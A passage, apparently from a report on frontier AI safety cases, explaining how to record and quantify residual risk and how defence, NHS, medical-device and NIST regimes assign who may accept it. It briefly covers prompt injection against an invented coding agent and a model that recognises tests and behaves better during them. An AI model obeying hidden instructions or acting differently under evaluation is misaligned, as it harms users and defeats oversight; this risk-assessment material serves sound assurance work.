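| Severity | The worst credible harm, in people or money | Guide 51 and Assurance 2.0 |
| Likelihood | A number and the period it covers | Guide 51 and Assurance 2.0; the period is synthesis |
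| Confidence | How sure the authors are, and why | Buhl and colleagues; Assurance 2.0 |
| Owner | One named person | Synthesis, using the risk owner described by Feakins and colleagues |
| Warning sign | What people would see if the statement had failed | Synthesis; *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends this for a whole case |
| Expiry | The date or event that ends the entry | Synthesis; the same review recommends a stated duration for a whole case |

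Likelihood and confidence need separate fields because an estimate of how often a failure happens doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. An author may have excellent evidence that a failure happens once in ten years, or may have guessed at once in a thousand years with hardly any evidence. The second rate is lower, but a decision-maker has less reason to rely on it.

### An invented example: a coding agent

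The company, people and figures in this example are invented. The company gives a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits software) write access to the code for its customer website. A human reviewer approves each change before it goes live. The draft safety case reads, "Risk is low and will be monitored."

Nobody could check that sentence or act on it, because it does not identify the risk, define "low" or name anyone to do the monitoring. To replace the sentence, the company gathers figures. The agent makes 12,000 changes a year. A security audit of 1,000 of them before review finds 2 serious flaws that would let an outsider read customer records. The company also plants 200 similar flaws to test the reviewers, who miss 12.

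12,000 × (2 ÷ 1,000) × (12 ÷ 200) = 1.44 serious flaws a year

The board had set a limit of one serious flaw every five years, or 0.2 a year, and the "low" risk is about seven times that. Under Assurance 2.0 this doubt is significant and cannot be left unresolved, so the company adds a second reviewer who specialises in security. In a new test with 200 planted flaws, the two reviewers together miss one. The estimate falls to 0.12 a year, or about one flaw every eight years. The company then writes three entries, all of which affect the claim that serious flaws from the agent go live no more than once in five years.

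| Field | Residual risk | Assumption | Known unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim affected | Flaws go live no more than once in five years | The same | The same |
| Statement | The agent writes a serious flaw by accident and both reviewers miss it. | Both reviewers will approve every change before it goes live. | How often could an outsider make the agent write a flaw by hiding instructions in code it reads? |
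| Evidence | 2 flaws in 1,000 audited changes; reviewers missed 1 of 200 planted flaws | The approval rule was on when checked on 1 October 2026. Nothing guarantees that it will stay on. | None. The audited changes involved no such attack. |
| What fails if it is false | If flaws are more common than estimated, the company may exceed its limit. | The review figures no longer apply. With no review, about 24 flaws a year would go live. | If attacks often work, the audit figure is too low. |
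| Severity | An outsider reads the records of up to 40,000 customers. | The same | The same, or worse if the attacker can choose the flaw |
| Likelihood | 0.12 a year, or an 11% chance of at least one flaw in a year | 2% chance that someone turns the rule off before the entry expires | No estimate |
| Confidence | Low. The audit found so few flaws that the true figure could plausibly be 0.43 a year. | Moderate. The 2% is the owner's judgement. | None until someone runs a test |
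| Owner | Ann Reed, head of engineering | Tom Hale, platform manager | Sue Park, head of security |
| Warning sign | Anyone finds a flaw of this kind in live code. | A change goes live without both approvals. | The agent follows an instruction in a file that its user did not give. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or a new version of the agent | 31 March 2027, or a change to the approval system | 30 November 2026, when test results are due. Until then the agent may not read outside code. |

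The best estimate of the residual risk is below the board's limit, but the higher figure of 0.43 is more than double that limit. The person who accepts the risk can see that the decision depends on a small audit, and may ask for a larger one before accepting. A second agent with the same record would raise the total to 0.24 a year, which is over the limit. Under Assurance 2.0, the doubt counts as minor because it is acceptable alone but not alongside another like it.

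The company has no likelihood for the known unknown, so for now it restricts what the agent can read. The calculation also assumes that the planted flaws were as hard to spot as the agent's own mistakes. If they were easier, the reviewers will miss more than 1 in 200, so that assumption needs an entry too.

### What does "very low" mean?

The draft's writer may sincerely have thought that 1.44 flaws a year was low. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described a similar problem in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 his office had called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65/35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him, their odds ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

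Defining probability terms elsewhere in a document helps readers less than putting the numbers beside the terms. In a 2009 experiment, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns official numerical ranges to its probability terms. Many volunteers' estimates fell outside those ranges, even when the volunteers could look the ranges up. Volunteers did better when the numbers appeared in the sentence beside the words.

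Official scales also define the same terms differently. "Very unlikely" means 5–20% in the US intelligence community's analytic standards and 0–10% in the IPCC's guidance. The coding agent's 11% chance of at least one flaw in a year is therefore "very unlikely" on the US scale but "unlikely" on the IPCC's.

Both scales are too coarse for catastrophic risks. The IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1%, so it applies both to a chance of 1 in 200 and to the 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used as their limit, which is 50,000 times smaller. Anthropic has rated risks from its models as "very low", but without a number, readers can't tell which part of such a range the company means.

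An author who wants to keep the words can put a number and a time period beside them every time. Where a single number would look too exact, *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) offers fuzzy sets, in which a value can belong to a category to some degree. An author might decide that 95% confidence is fully "high" and 85% only partly so. *Certus* also lets users write rules for combining these judgements through an argument. Such rules are needed because a long chain of "high" ratings does not justify high confidence overall. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 15 to 25 "highs" might combine to make a "medium".

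Aviation offers an example of a phrase with a fixed meaning. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, US guidance requires catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of all aircraft of a type. A modern type makes between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each, so the wording amounts to roughly one failure in a billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers therefore need other grounds for believing the figure, and an entry that includes a figure this small should state the grounds for it in the evidence and confidence fields.

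## How much do doubtful assumptions and unknown hazards add to the risk?

A doubtful assumption can add far more risk than the safety case states. An estimate such as 1 in 100,000 holds only if the argument behind it is right, and when an estimate is this small, the chance of a mistake in the argument often matters more than the estimate itself. Unknown hazards are harder to measure, but testers can estimate how often they will encounter new kinds of failure. These calculations also rely on assumptions, several of which don't hold for frontier AI.

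### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, split the probability of a catastrophe into two parts:

P(harm) = P(harm | A) × P(A) + P(harm | not A) × P(not A)

A means that the argument is sound. For a safety case, this mostly means that its assumptions hold, although Ord and colleagues also count an argument as unsound if its arithmetic is wrong. P(A) is the probability that A is true, and P(not A) is 1 − P(A). The vertical bar means "given", so P(harm | A) is the probability of harm if the assumptions hold, and P(harm | not A) is the probability of harm if they don't. A safety case normally reports only P(harm | A).

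Suppose a developer puts the annual risk of a serious incident at 1 in 100,000, assuming that its monitoring catches misuse. There is a 2% chance that the monitoring does not work, in which case the risk is 1 in 100.

(0.00001 × 0.98) + (0.01 × 0.02) = 0.0000098 + 0.0002 = 0.0002098

The total risk is about 2.1 in 10,000, or 21 times the headline figure, and 95% of it comes from the possibility that the monitoring does not work. New safeguards that cut the headline risk to zero would therefore reduce the total only to 2.0 in 10,000, while halving the doubt about the monitoring would reduce it to 1.1 in 10,000.

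The total risk also can't be lower than the second half of the formula. If the risk is 1 in 100 when an assumption fails, a developer must be at least 99.999% sure of that assumption to meet the limit of 1 in 10 million that Buhl and colleagues used.

The 2% is invented, and a real author would have to justify it. Ord and colleagues looked to other fields for a rough minimum error rate. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases. Neither figure comes from safety cases, but they make it hard to believe that a long and novel argument has only a one in a million chance of being wrong.

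Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, put the chance that it would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the estimate. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw after the accelerator had been running for five years. The analysis had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but people could only observe a universe in which their planet had survived. Their corrected estimate was even lower, less than 1 in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

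Doubt about an argument could in principle lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The correction matters much less for larger risks, since adding 0.001 percentage points doubles a risk of 0.001% but only raises a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

A second argument that does not share the first one's assumptions can reduce the doubt considerably. Physicists argued that any black hole made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate, and separately that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. In the monitoring example, suppose a second safeguard also has a 2% chance of not working, but when it works, it keeps the risk at 1 in 100,000 even without monitoring. If the two fail independently, there is a 0.04% chance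 that both fail, and the total risk drops to 1.4 in 100,000. If the same team built both on the same test results, the true risk could be much closer to the original 2.1 in 10,000.

### What a clean run of tests supports

Developers often support P(harm | A) with tests in which nothing went wrong. Let n be the number of trials and p the probability of a harmful answer in each. If the trials are independent, the probability that all of them come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

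(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 clean trials, p could still be as high as 0.3%. If people make 100,000 attempts, up to about 300 could succeed. In the coding-agent example, if an audit of 1,000 changes had found no flaws, the true flaw rate could still have been 3 per 1,000, which is more than the 2 that the auditors actually found.

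The figure of 300 is an upper bound, and the true number could be zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that when testers see no harmful answers, the standard exact method gives a lower bound of zero. A safety case should therefore report "up to 0.3%" rather than "0%" or "0.3%".

The bound shrinks slowly, so testers need 3 million clean trials to support a rate of 1 in a million. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that testers will usually miss harmful answers that rare if they generate only ten answers per prompt.

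Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much a test with no harmful answers should change a reader's estimate of how often a model gives them. If the reader is unsure whether the rate is 1 in 1,000 requests or 1 in 2,000, a clean run on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, cuts the odds of the higher rate by only 23%. If the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, 458 clean answers cut the odds of the higher rate tenfold. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

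Testing a model with better attacks can provide stronger evidence of safety than adding more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a skilled attack campaign would succeed against an unsafe model 90% of the time and against a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails once, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts for the same reduction where the harm rate in question is 1 in 1,000. But the percentages are invented, and a developer would need to know how the campaign performs against both safe and unsafe models. Most reports give only an attack success rate, which is not enough to calculate how much a failed campaign should lower the odds.

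### Why the 3/n bound fails for AI models

The bound assumes that each test is drawn independently from the mix of requests the model will receive in use, and that the testers recognise every harmful answer. Real tests of AI models rarely meet all these conditions.

Test prompts are often unrepresentative. If 1,000 prompts are 20 rewordings each of 50 ideas, the number of independent trials may be closer to 50, which would raise the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers from 0.3% to about 6%. Even a varied set of English prompts is weak evidence of how the model responds in Welsh. If an automatic scorer recognises only 60% of harmful answers, 1,000 trials with no detected harm support a bound of 0.5% rather than 0.3%.

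The 3/n bound also holds only if the success rate is fixed, and attackers adapt to raise it. Someone whose first prompt fails will try another, and someone who finds a prompt that works can publish it. Other people can then copy it and succeed nearly every time, so the 300 successes are no longer an upper limit.

The hardest case is a model that recognises tests and behaves better during them. If it refuses a request because it has detected a test, running 10,000 more tests will only produce more refusals and reveal nothing about its behaviour in use. Kaur argues that combining many such tests does not solve the problem, because the model uses the same strategy in all of them. An author who relies on 3/n should therefore record "the model does not behave differently in tests" as an assumption and apply Ord and colleagues' formula to it.

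### Adding several risks together

A decision-maker who accepts ten small risks also accepts their combination. If r is the probability of each risk and k is the number of risks, and the risks are independent, then:

P(at least one occurs) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

Ten independent risks of 1 in 1,000 give a total risk of 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%. Adding the ten probabilities gives almost the same answer, and the sum is an upper limit even if the risks are connected.

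Connected risks are more likely to occur together. Suppose the ten risks all depend on one monitoring system, which has a 1% chance of being down. While it is down, each harm has a 10% chance of occurring, and otherwise none of them can occur. Each harm still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring. The chance of at least one harm falls to about 0.65%, but the chance of two or more rises to 0.26%, nearly 60 times what it would be if the risks were independent. An organisation that can cope with one incident at a time may not cope with several at once.

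Common causes of failure matter more when a safety case relies on several layers of protection. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the invented example of a care robot whose three safety layers fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three layers would fail together 0.04% of the time. But some of the layers share a language model, and the example assumes a joint failure rate of 0.4%, ten times as high. An author who multiplies failure rates should therefore name anything the layers share, such as a model, a training dataset or a supplier.

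Doubts about an argument add up in the same way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a fragment of a cyber misuse case with seven inputs, all of which must be true. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each input. The fragment includes claims about detecting attacks, revising the safety case and taking the model offline. One overstretched team might be responsible for all three, so treating them as independent could be a mistake.

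Developers have made little progress on combining risks. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that company frameworks tend to accept risks one at a time and often leave out how to judge the total. They also see the variety of harms as making risks harder to combine. A probability that "at least one" harm occurs counts a privacy breach and a pandemic equally, so a decision-maker needs the list of individual risks as well as the total.

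### Estimating hazards that nobody has listed

Nobody can assign a probability to a particular hazard they have never thought of. It is possible, though, to estimate the combined probability of everything that a set of tests has missed. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, does this by counting the kinds of event that testers have seen exactly once:

U ≈ f₁ ÷ n

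U is the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind, f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, and n is the number of observations. An observation in the sample would have been new to someone who had seen all the others only if it was the sole example of its kind. The share of such observations is f₁/n, so that is a reasonable guess at U.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied the estimate to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer generates millions of inputs and feeds them to software to see whether it crashes. Each input makes the software follow a path through its code. After 12 hours in a test of image-processing software, the fuzzer had generated 63.6 million inputs, and the software had followed 447 paths exactly once.

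447 ÷ 63,600,000 ≈ 0.000007, or 7 in a million

Twelve hours later the estimate had fallen to 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, but an untried path could still cause one. If the tools recognise every vulnerability that an input triggers, the chance that the next input reveals a new vulnerability is at most U. Böhme therefore uses U as a measure of residual risk, which a tester can compare with an agreed limit when deciding whether to stop testing.

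Suppose a developer reviews 10,000 conversations from a pilot and sorts the failures by kind. Twelve kinds of failure appear exactly once, while every other kind, as well as ordinary harmless conversation, appears more than once. The estimated share of future conversations involving a kind of failure that the pilot missed is 12 ÷ 10,000, or 0.12%, which is about 1,200 of the next million.

The estimate can be far off in a small sample. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds whatever the underlying distribution. With a probability of at least 1 − γ, the error is no larger than:

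1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ n)

Here γ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With 10,000 conversations and γ at 5%, the permitted error is about 5 percentage points, more than 40 times the estimate of 0.12%. The real error is probably much smaller, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case, but the developer has not proved a figure near 0.12%. The estimate can also give false reassurance, because it is zero whenever no kind of failure appears exactly once, although hazards may remain.

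Good-Turing assumes that future observations will come from the same source as past ones. Böhme warns that his results apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate, and only if it does not change its strategy as it learns. The fuzzer in his test did change its strategy. After ten minutes, it had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and a related forecasting method predicted that coverage would reach 71.7% in another five minutes, but it reached 83.3%. A pilot with cooperative customers has the same weakness when used to predict what attackers will find.

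The standard estimate requires testers to fix the sample size in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a newer version, with a bound that stays valid if testers check results as they arrive and decide whether to continue. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that testers have seen, but too rarely to judge. Neither version measures how severe an unseen failure would be, and a hazard that kills thousands of people can be so rare that it adds almost nothing to U.

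### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually have some grounds for confidence before testing starts, such as a careful design process. In Bayesian methods, this confidence is expressed as a prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate and is then updated with test results. Few people could honestly specify a whole prior, so in conservative Bayesian inference the assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence justifies. The result is the lowest confidence given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

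Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain the basic version. The assessor starts with confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than a demanding target, ε. The system has to meet a looser limit, b. After n independent tests without a failure, the most pessimistic prior puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest of the probability just above b. The confidence c that the system meets the limit is then:

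c = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In one example, θ is 75%, ε is 1 in 100,000 and b is 1 in 10,000. Under the formula, 10,000 clean tests raise the confidence to 88%. Reaching 95% takes about 20,500 tests, or about 32,700 if the assessor starts at 50%. The method is conservative about everything the assessor doesn't specify, but it accepts θ as given, so an overconfident assessor still gets an overconfident answer. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) shows that the method can also be severe. With some starting beliefs, no number of clean tests after a single failure will be enough.

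The formula assumes that tests are independent. Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor allows any chance that tests tend to succeed or fail together, confidence first rises and then falls as clean results accumulate. After a very long clean run, the assessor must consider that the tests may be too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. A few isolated failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would, because they are evidence against the results all going the same way.

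Software that may be free of faults is an exception, because a perfect system would produce a long clean run. Salako and Zhao do not think this exception applies to self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning, and it seems no more likely to apply to a large language model. For an AI developer, a million clean results are therefore weak evidence until someone has shown that the tests can catch a bad model, for instance by running them on a model deliberately trained to misbehave.

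### Do numbers mislead when the inputs are guesses?

Many safety engineers distrust calculations like these. Of 19 practitioners interviewed in a study cited by *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, 13 viewed quantitative methods for assessing confidence negatively and only one viewed them positively. Some doubted that anyone could reduce qualitative evidence to a single reliable number. Graydon and Holloway, who reviewed the methods, found that their advocates usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some gave implausible results. Under simple multiplication, every extra claim with any doubt attached lowers the total, so a thorough safety case can score worse than a sketchy one.

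Bloomfield and Rushby expect their own approach to avoid most of this criticism, because they calculate probabilities only after checking that the argument is sound. But they too give little weight to the absolute figures and recommend them mainly for comparing versions of an argument. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming case also declined to give point estimates.

Critics also worry that a decision-maker may remember "1 in 100,000" and forget the caveats. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and that some hazards, such as loss of control over an AI system, have no relevant historical data. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an extreme example. A physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider mentioned a probability of disaster below 1 in 10⁴⁰, but the chance that this estimate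 is wrong is vastly greater than that.

Supporters of numerical estimates reply that somebody has to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials to rely on. Rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and doing nothing is also a choice with risks. An assessor who refuses to give a number still has to judge whether the risk is low enough, and that judgement will be harder for others to check.

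Ord and colleagues add that crude inputs can be enough to show that an estimate is wrong, and they apply this to their own paper. Suppose a safety report gives a risk of 1 in a billion and their method raises it to 1 in a million. A reader who thinks the method is 90% likely to be mistaken should still put the risk at about 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

The critics are right about single figures, and the supporters are right that leaving out the numbers does not remove the guesswork. An author can address both concerns by calculating the risk for a range of guesses. In the monitoring example, suppose the experts cannot agree on the 2% and would accept anything from 0.5% to 10%. The total risk then lies between 0.6 and 10 in 10,000. Even the lowest value is six times the headline figure of 1 in 100,000, so the headline figure is too low whichever expert is right. If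 the company's limit is 1 in 100, it can accept the risk without resolving the disagreement. If the limit is 2 in 10,000, the decision depends on which guess is used, and the risk owner needs to have the monitoring tested before anyone signs.

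## How do other safety industries decide who may accept residual risk?

In the US military, the size of a risk determines how senior an official must be to accept it. In English health care, a clinician with safety training reviews the safety case for software and senior management approves it, once at the manufacturer and again at the hospital or surgery that uses the software. Medical device makers judge each residual risk separately, then judge the total, and tell users about the significant risks. In US federal agencies, one official authorises a computer system, with conditions and usually an end date. Except in medical devices, the last person to sign usually does not work for the company that built the product.

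### US defence: larger risks need more senior signatures

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012) is the military standard known as MIL-STD-882E. The current edition is an amended version from September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A successor may follow. A working group found 62 gaps in the standard, according to 2024 slides published by NDIA, an American defence industry association.

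MIL-STD-882E defines acceptable risk as risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to society's values, but the MIL-STD-882E definition sets no limit. The protection therefore depends on who the authority is and what that person has to see before signing.

Assessors first rate the severity of the possible accident. A catastrophic one could kill or totally disable someone, do significant and irreversible damage to the environment, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause permanent partial disability, put three or more people in hospital, or cost at least $1 million. A marginal accident could cost someone a day's work through injury, or at least $100,000, and a negligible one would do less. The assessors then rate how likely the accident is, and the two ratings together give the risk level:

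| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The assessors may also rate a hazard "eliminated", but only if it no longer exists. They can never base that rating on training, warnings or protective equipment.

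The Department of Defense's *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020) names the officials who may accept each level of risk. A programme manager can accept Low and Medium risks. Serious risks go to the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, who heads acquisition for a service such as the Army, or to the equivalent official for the entire department.

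Suppose, with invented figures, that the Army is buying 500 driverless supply trucks, and engineers find that a truck could reverse over a soldier it has not detected. The hazard is catastrophic because it could kill someone. The engineers estimate a 1 in 200 chance of such a death over the life of one truck. The standard's example figures class chances from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 as "occasional", so the risk is High and the acquisition executive must sign for it. The engineers then add a sensor bar that stops the truck in 95% of these cases. The chance falls to 1 in 4,000, which counts as "remote", and the risk becomes Serious. The engineers would have to reduce the chance a further 250-fold, to below 1 in a million, before the programme manager could sign for it.

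"Remote" covers probabilities from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The chance of at least one death across the fleet is about 12% if the probability per truck is 1 in 4,000, but about 0.06% if it is 1 in 900,000. The matrix rates both "Serious" and assigns them the same signatory, so an official who sees only the rating can't tell them apart.

For Serious and High risks, a user representative must formally agree before the official can accept. For a test, the representative comes from the command responsible for the people exposed. The standard also requires the representative to be at an equivalent level to the official, so a junior officer cannot be sent to agree with a general. (The Nimrod team had failed to involve the aircraft's users.)

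The representative matters partly because the officials who accept risk also answer for cost and schedule. That pressure may be growing. *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (Lopez, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Pentagon's head, Pete Hegseth, announced a reorganisation of program executive offices under portfolio acquisition executives, each a "single accountable official", partly to buy weapons as quickly as possible. The Air Force gave its program executive officers the new title on 4 July 2026, according to *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (AFACPO, 2026). The person who accepts a Serious risk there is now presumably a portfolio acquisition executive with a mandate to buy quickly.

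### When the safeguards or the analysis are unfinished

MIL-STD-882E dropped the term "residual mishap risk", which an earlier edition of the standard had used for the risk left after engineers had applied or exhausted every mitigation. Slides from NDIA link the change to a 2007 policy that required officials to accept a risk before anyone was exposed to it. People often test equipment before all its safeguards are ready, so an official who waits to learn the risk left after every mitigation will sign after people have already been exposed. If soldiers are going to try out the trucks before the sensor bar arrives, the acquisition executive has to accept the High risk first.

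Engineers can't estimate software's chance of failure from historical data as they can for a mechanical part, so MIL-STD-882E classifies software by how much control it has and how severe the consequences of failure could be. Software that controls a potentially lethal vehicle falls into the strictest class, even if an independent safety device can intervene. The programme must then analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth.

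If the programme leaves out any of this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager can pay for the missing work or ask a more senior official to accept the High risk. In the truck example, the estimate of 1 in 4,000 would not help if nobody had finished analysing the software that detects soldiers. Missing evidence therefore makes approval harder to get, whereas in many safety cases an unanswered question has no effect on who signs.

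This rule would be hard to meet for a frontier model. Developers can test the model and inspect its code, but most of its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers that nobody can yet interpret the way they would a design document. A strict reading might therefore leave the risk at High permanently, which would be awkward for developers but would fairly reflect how little anyone knows.

### Health software in England: a clinician reviews and management approves

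In England, the standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2, date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Health bodies must "have regard to" the standards, a weaker duty than compliance, but NHS England expects future versions to use stronger legal powers. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

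The manufacturer starts a hazard log, which lists how the software could harm a patient, what controls exist, and how much risk remains. The manufacturer also summarises the argument and evidence in a clinical safety case report. A Clinical Safety Officer, who must be a registered health professional with training in clinical risk management, oversees the work. The officer's duties can include running hazard workshops and judging the evidence that clinical risks "have been mitigated or accepted", according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*. The NHS standards directory describes one published safety case in which the officer used clinical experience to judge whether the safeguards were appropriate and effective.

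Senior management then approves the report. 8fold Governance's *What is DCB0160?* describes this step for organisations that use the software. Management's approval commits the organisation, with the clinician providing expertise. Unlike in US defence, a larger risk does not automatically go to a more senior person. The example matrix in the NHS guidance scores risks from 1 to 5 and treats 4 and 5 as unacceptable, so a high score stops the approval.

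The hospital or surgery has to repeat the safety assessment because it knows things the manufacturer does not. Concentric Health, a software supplier, gives customers a *DCB0160 clinical safety case report* template for recording that they have reviewed its documents. Each customer keeps its own hazard log, which covers local factors, local controls and its assessment of residual risk.

An ambient scribe, an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, shows why the second assessment is needed. Suppose a scribe leaves a drug allergy out of 1 note in 2,000. The manufacturer assumes that doctors check the draft and catch 90% of these omissions, so 1 note in 20,000 goes into the record without the allergy. In a busy surgery, doctors may catch only half, which raises the rate to 1 in 4,000, five times as high with the same software. Only the surgery can find out how many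 omissions its doctors catch, and its own managers have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

Requiring a signature does little if nobody checks for it. NHS England told organisations in April 2025 guidance that ambient scribes fall under both standards, but two months later its national chief clinical information officer warned that non-compliant products were in wide use. NHS England also acknowledges that the standards do not adequately cover the new risks of AI and ambient voice technology. Participants in 11 focus groups it held in 2025 wanted the standards to stay mandatory, with better tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for ignoring them.

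Under one NHS assurance scheme, suppliers submit their risk management plan, safety case report and hazard log, and a central clinical safety group issues a Clinical Authority to Release once it has signed off the evidence. According to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, the release also depends on other checks, including reviews of the product's capabilities.

Even a careful sign-off can leave it unclear which version the signatory saw. The safety report for the *Clinical Referral Information Standard* (2019) names its reviewers and dates their reviews. One Clinical Safety Officer's review is dated 3 December 2018, but a second officer's feedback was incorporated nine days later, and the report became final on 8 January 2019. The first officer may well have seen the later changes, but the dates do not show it. A version number beside each signature would show which version each officer signed.

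### Medical devices: each risk, then the total

Under ISO 14971:2019, the international standard for medical device risk management, a manufacturer's top management sets the policy for deciding which risks are acceptable. The risk management plan for each device sets criteria based on that policy. After adding safeguards, the manufacturer compares each residual risk with those criteria. If a risk is still too high and no further safeguard is practicable, the manufacturer may accept it only if the medical benefits of the intended use outweigh it, so a heart valve can carry a greater risk than a thermometer.

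The manufacturer next has to judge the overall residual risk, weighing all the remaining risks together against the device's benefits. The total can be unacceptable even if each risk is acceptable on its own. For example, an infusion pump might have a separate alarm for each of 12 hazards. Each alarm might work well when tested alone, but on a ward they could sound so often that nurses start to ignore them. Ziosi and colleagues found that frontier AI frameworks often omit this overall judgement, although the EU AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

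If the total residual risk is acceptable, the manufacturer must disclose the significant risks in the documents that accompany the device. Doctors and patients can then take them into account. They usually have no say in which risks count as significant, because the manufacturer decides that too.

Under ISO 14971, before a medical device goes on sale, people with the appropriate authority review whether the manufacturer has followed its risk management plan and whether the overall residual risk is acceptable. They record the result in a risk management report. The standard does not specify their rank. Their acceptance has no fixed end date, but the manufacturer must keep collecting information and reconsider the risk if it learns something new.

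The people who accept the risk therefore work for the company that profits from the device, and regulators provide the outside check. In the EU, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence and certify a higher-risk device. In the United States, most such devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

### US federal computer systems: permission with an end date

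The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) Risk Management Framework for federal computer systems, last revised in December 2018, deals with security and privacy rather than physical injury. Its rules for accepting risk are unusually precise, and a developer could adapt many of them to an AI model.

Each system has an authorizing official, a senior government official or executive who takes responsibility for the risk of running it. A representative may do the preparatory work, but only the official may make and sign the decision. The official receives the system's security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a "plan of action and milestones", which lists known weaknesses and the dates for fixing them. The official then decides whether to authorize the system.

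An authorisation states the conditions of use and its end date. An official might, for example, let a payroll system run for a year if it stays off outside networks until its team fixes a login flaw. After the year, the agency needs a new decision to keep running the system. Agencies that monitor a system continuously may replace the end date with regular reviews.

The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) applies the NIST framework to military systems. The previous edition, *DoDI 8510.01* (2014), required every system to have an authorizing official, who authorised its operation on the basis of "achieving and maintaining an acceptable risk posture". According to AFACPO's *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, the programme office in the Air Force supplies the evidence, and the authorizing official accepts the risk, approves the plan of action and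 sets the operating conditions. In September 2025, the Pentagon announced a replacement for its version of the framework, intended to rely less on checklists and more on continuous monitoring.

The authorizing official is independent of the software's supplier but not of the agency, which may badly want the system, and a refusal can delay the official's own colleagues. The approval's end date helps because someone must sign again to keep an unsafe system running, which an open-ended approval would allow without any further decision.

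### How the UK Ministry of Defence approves AI

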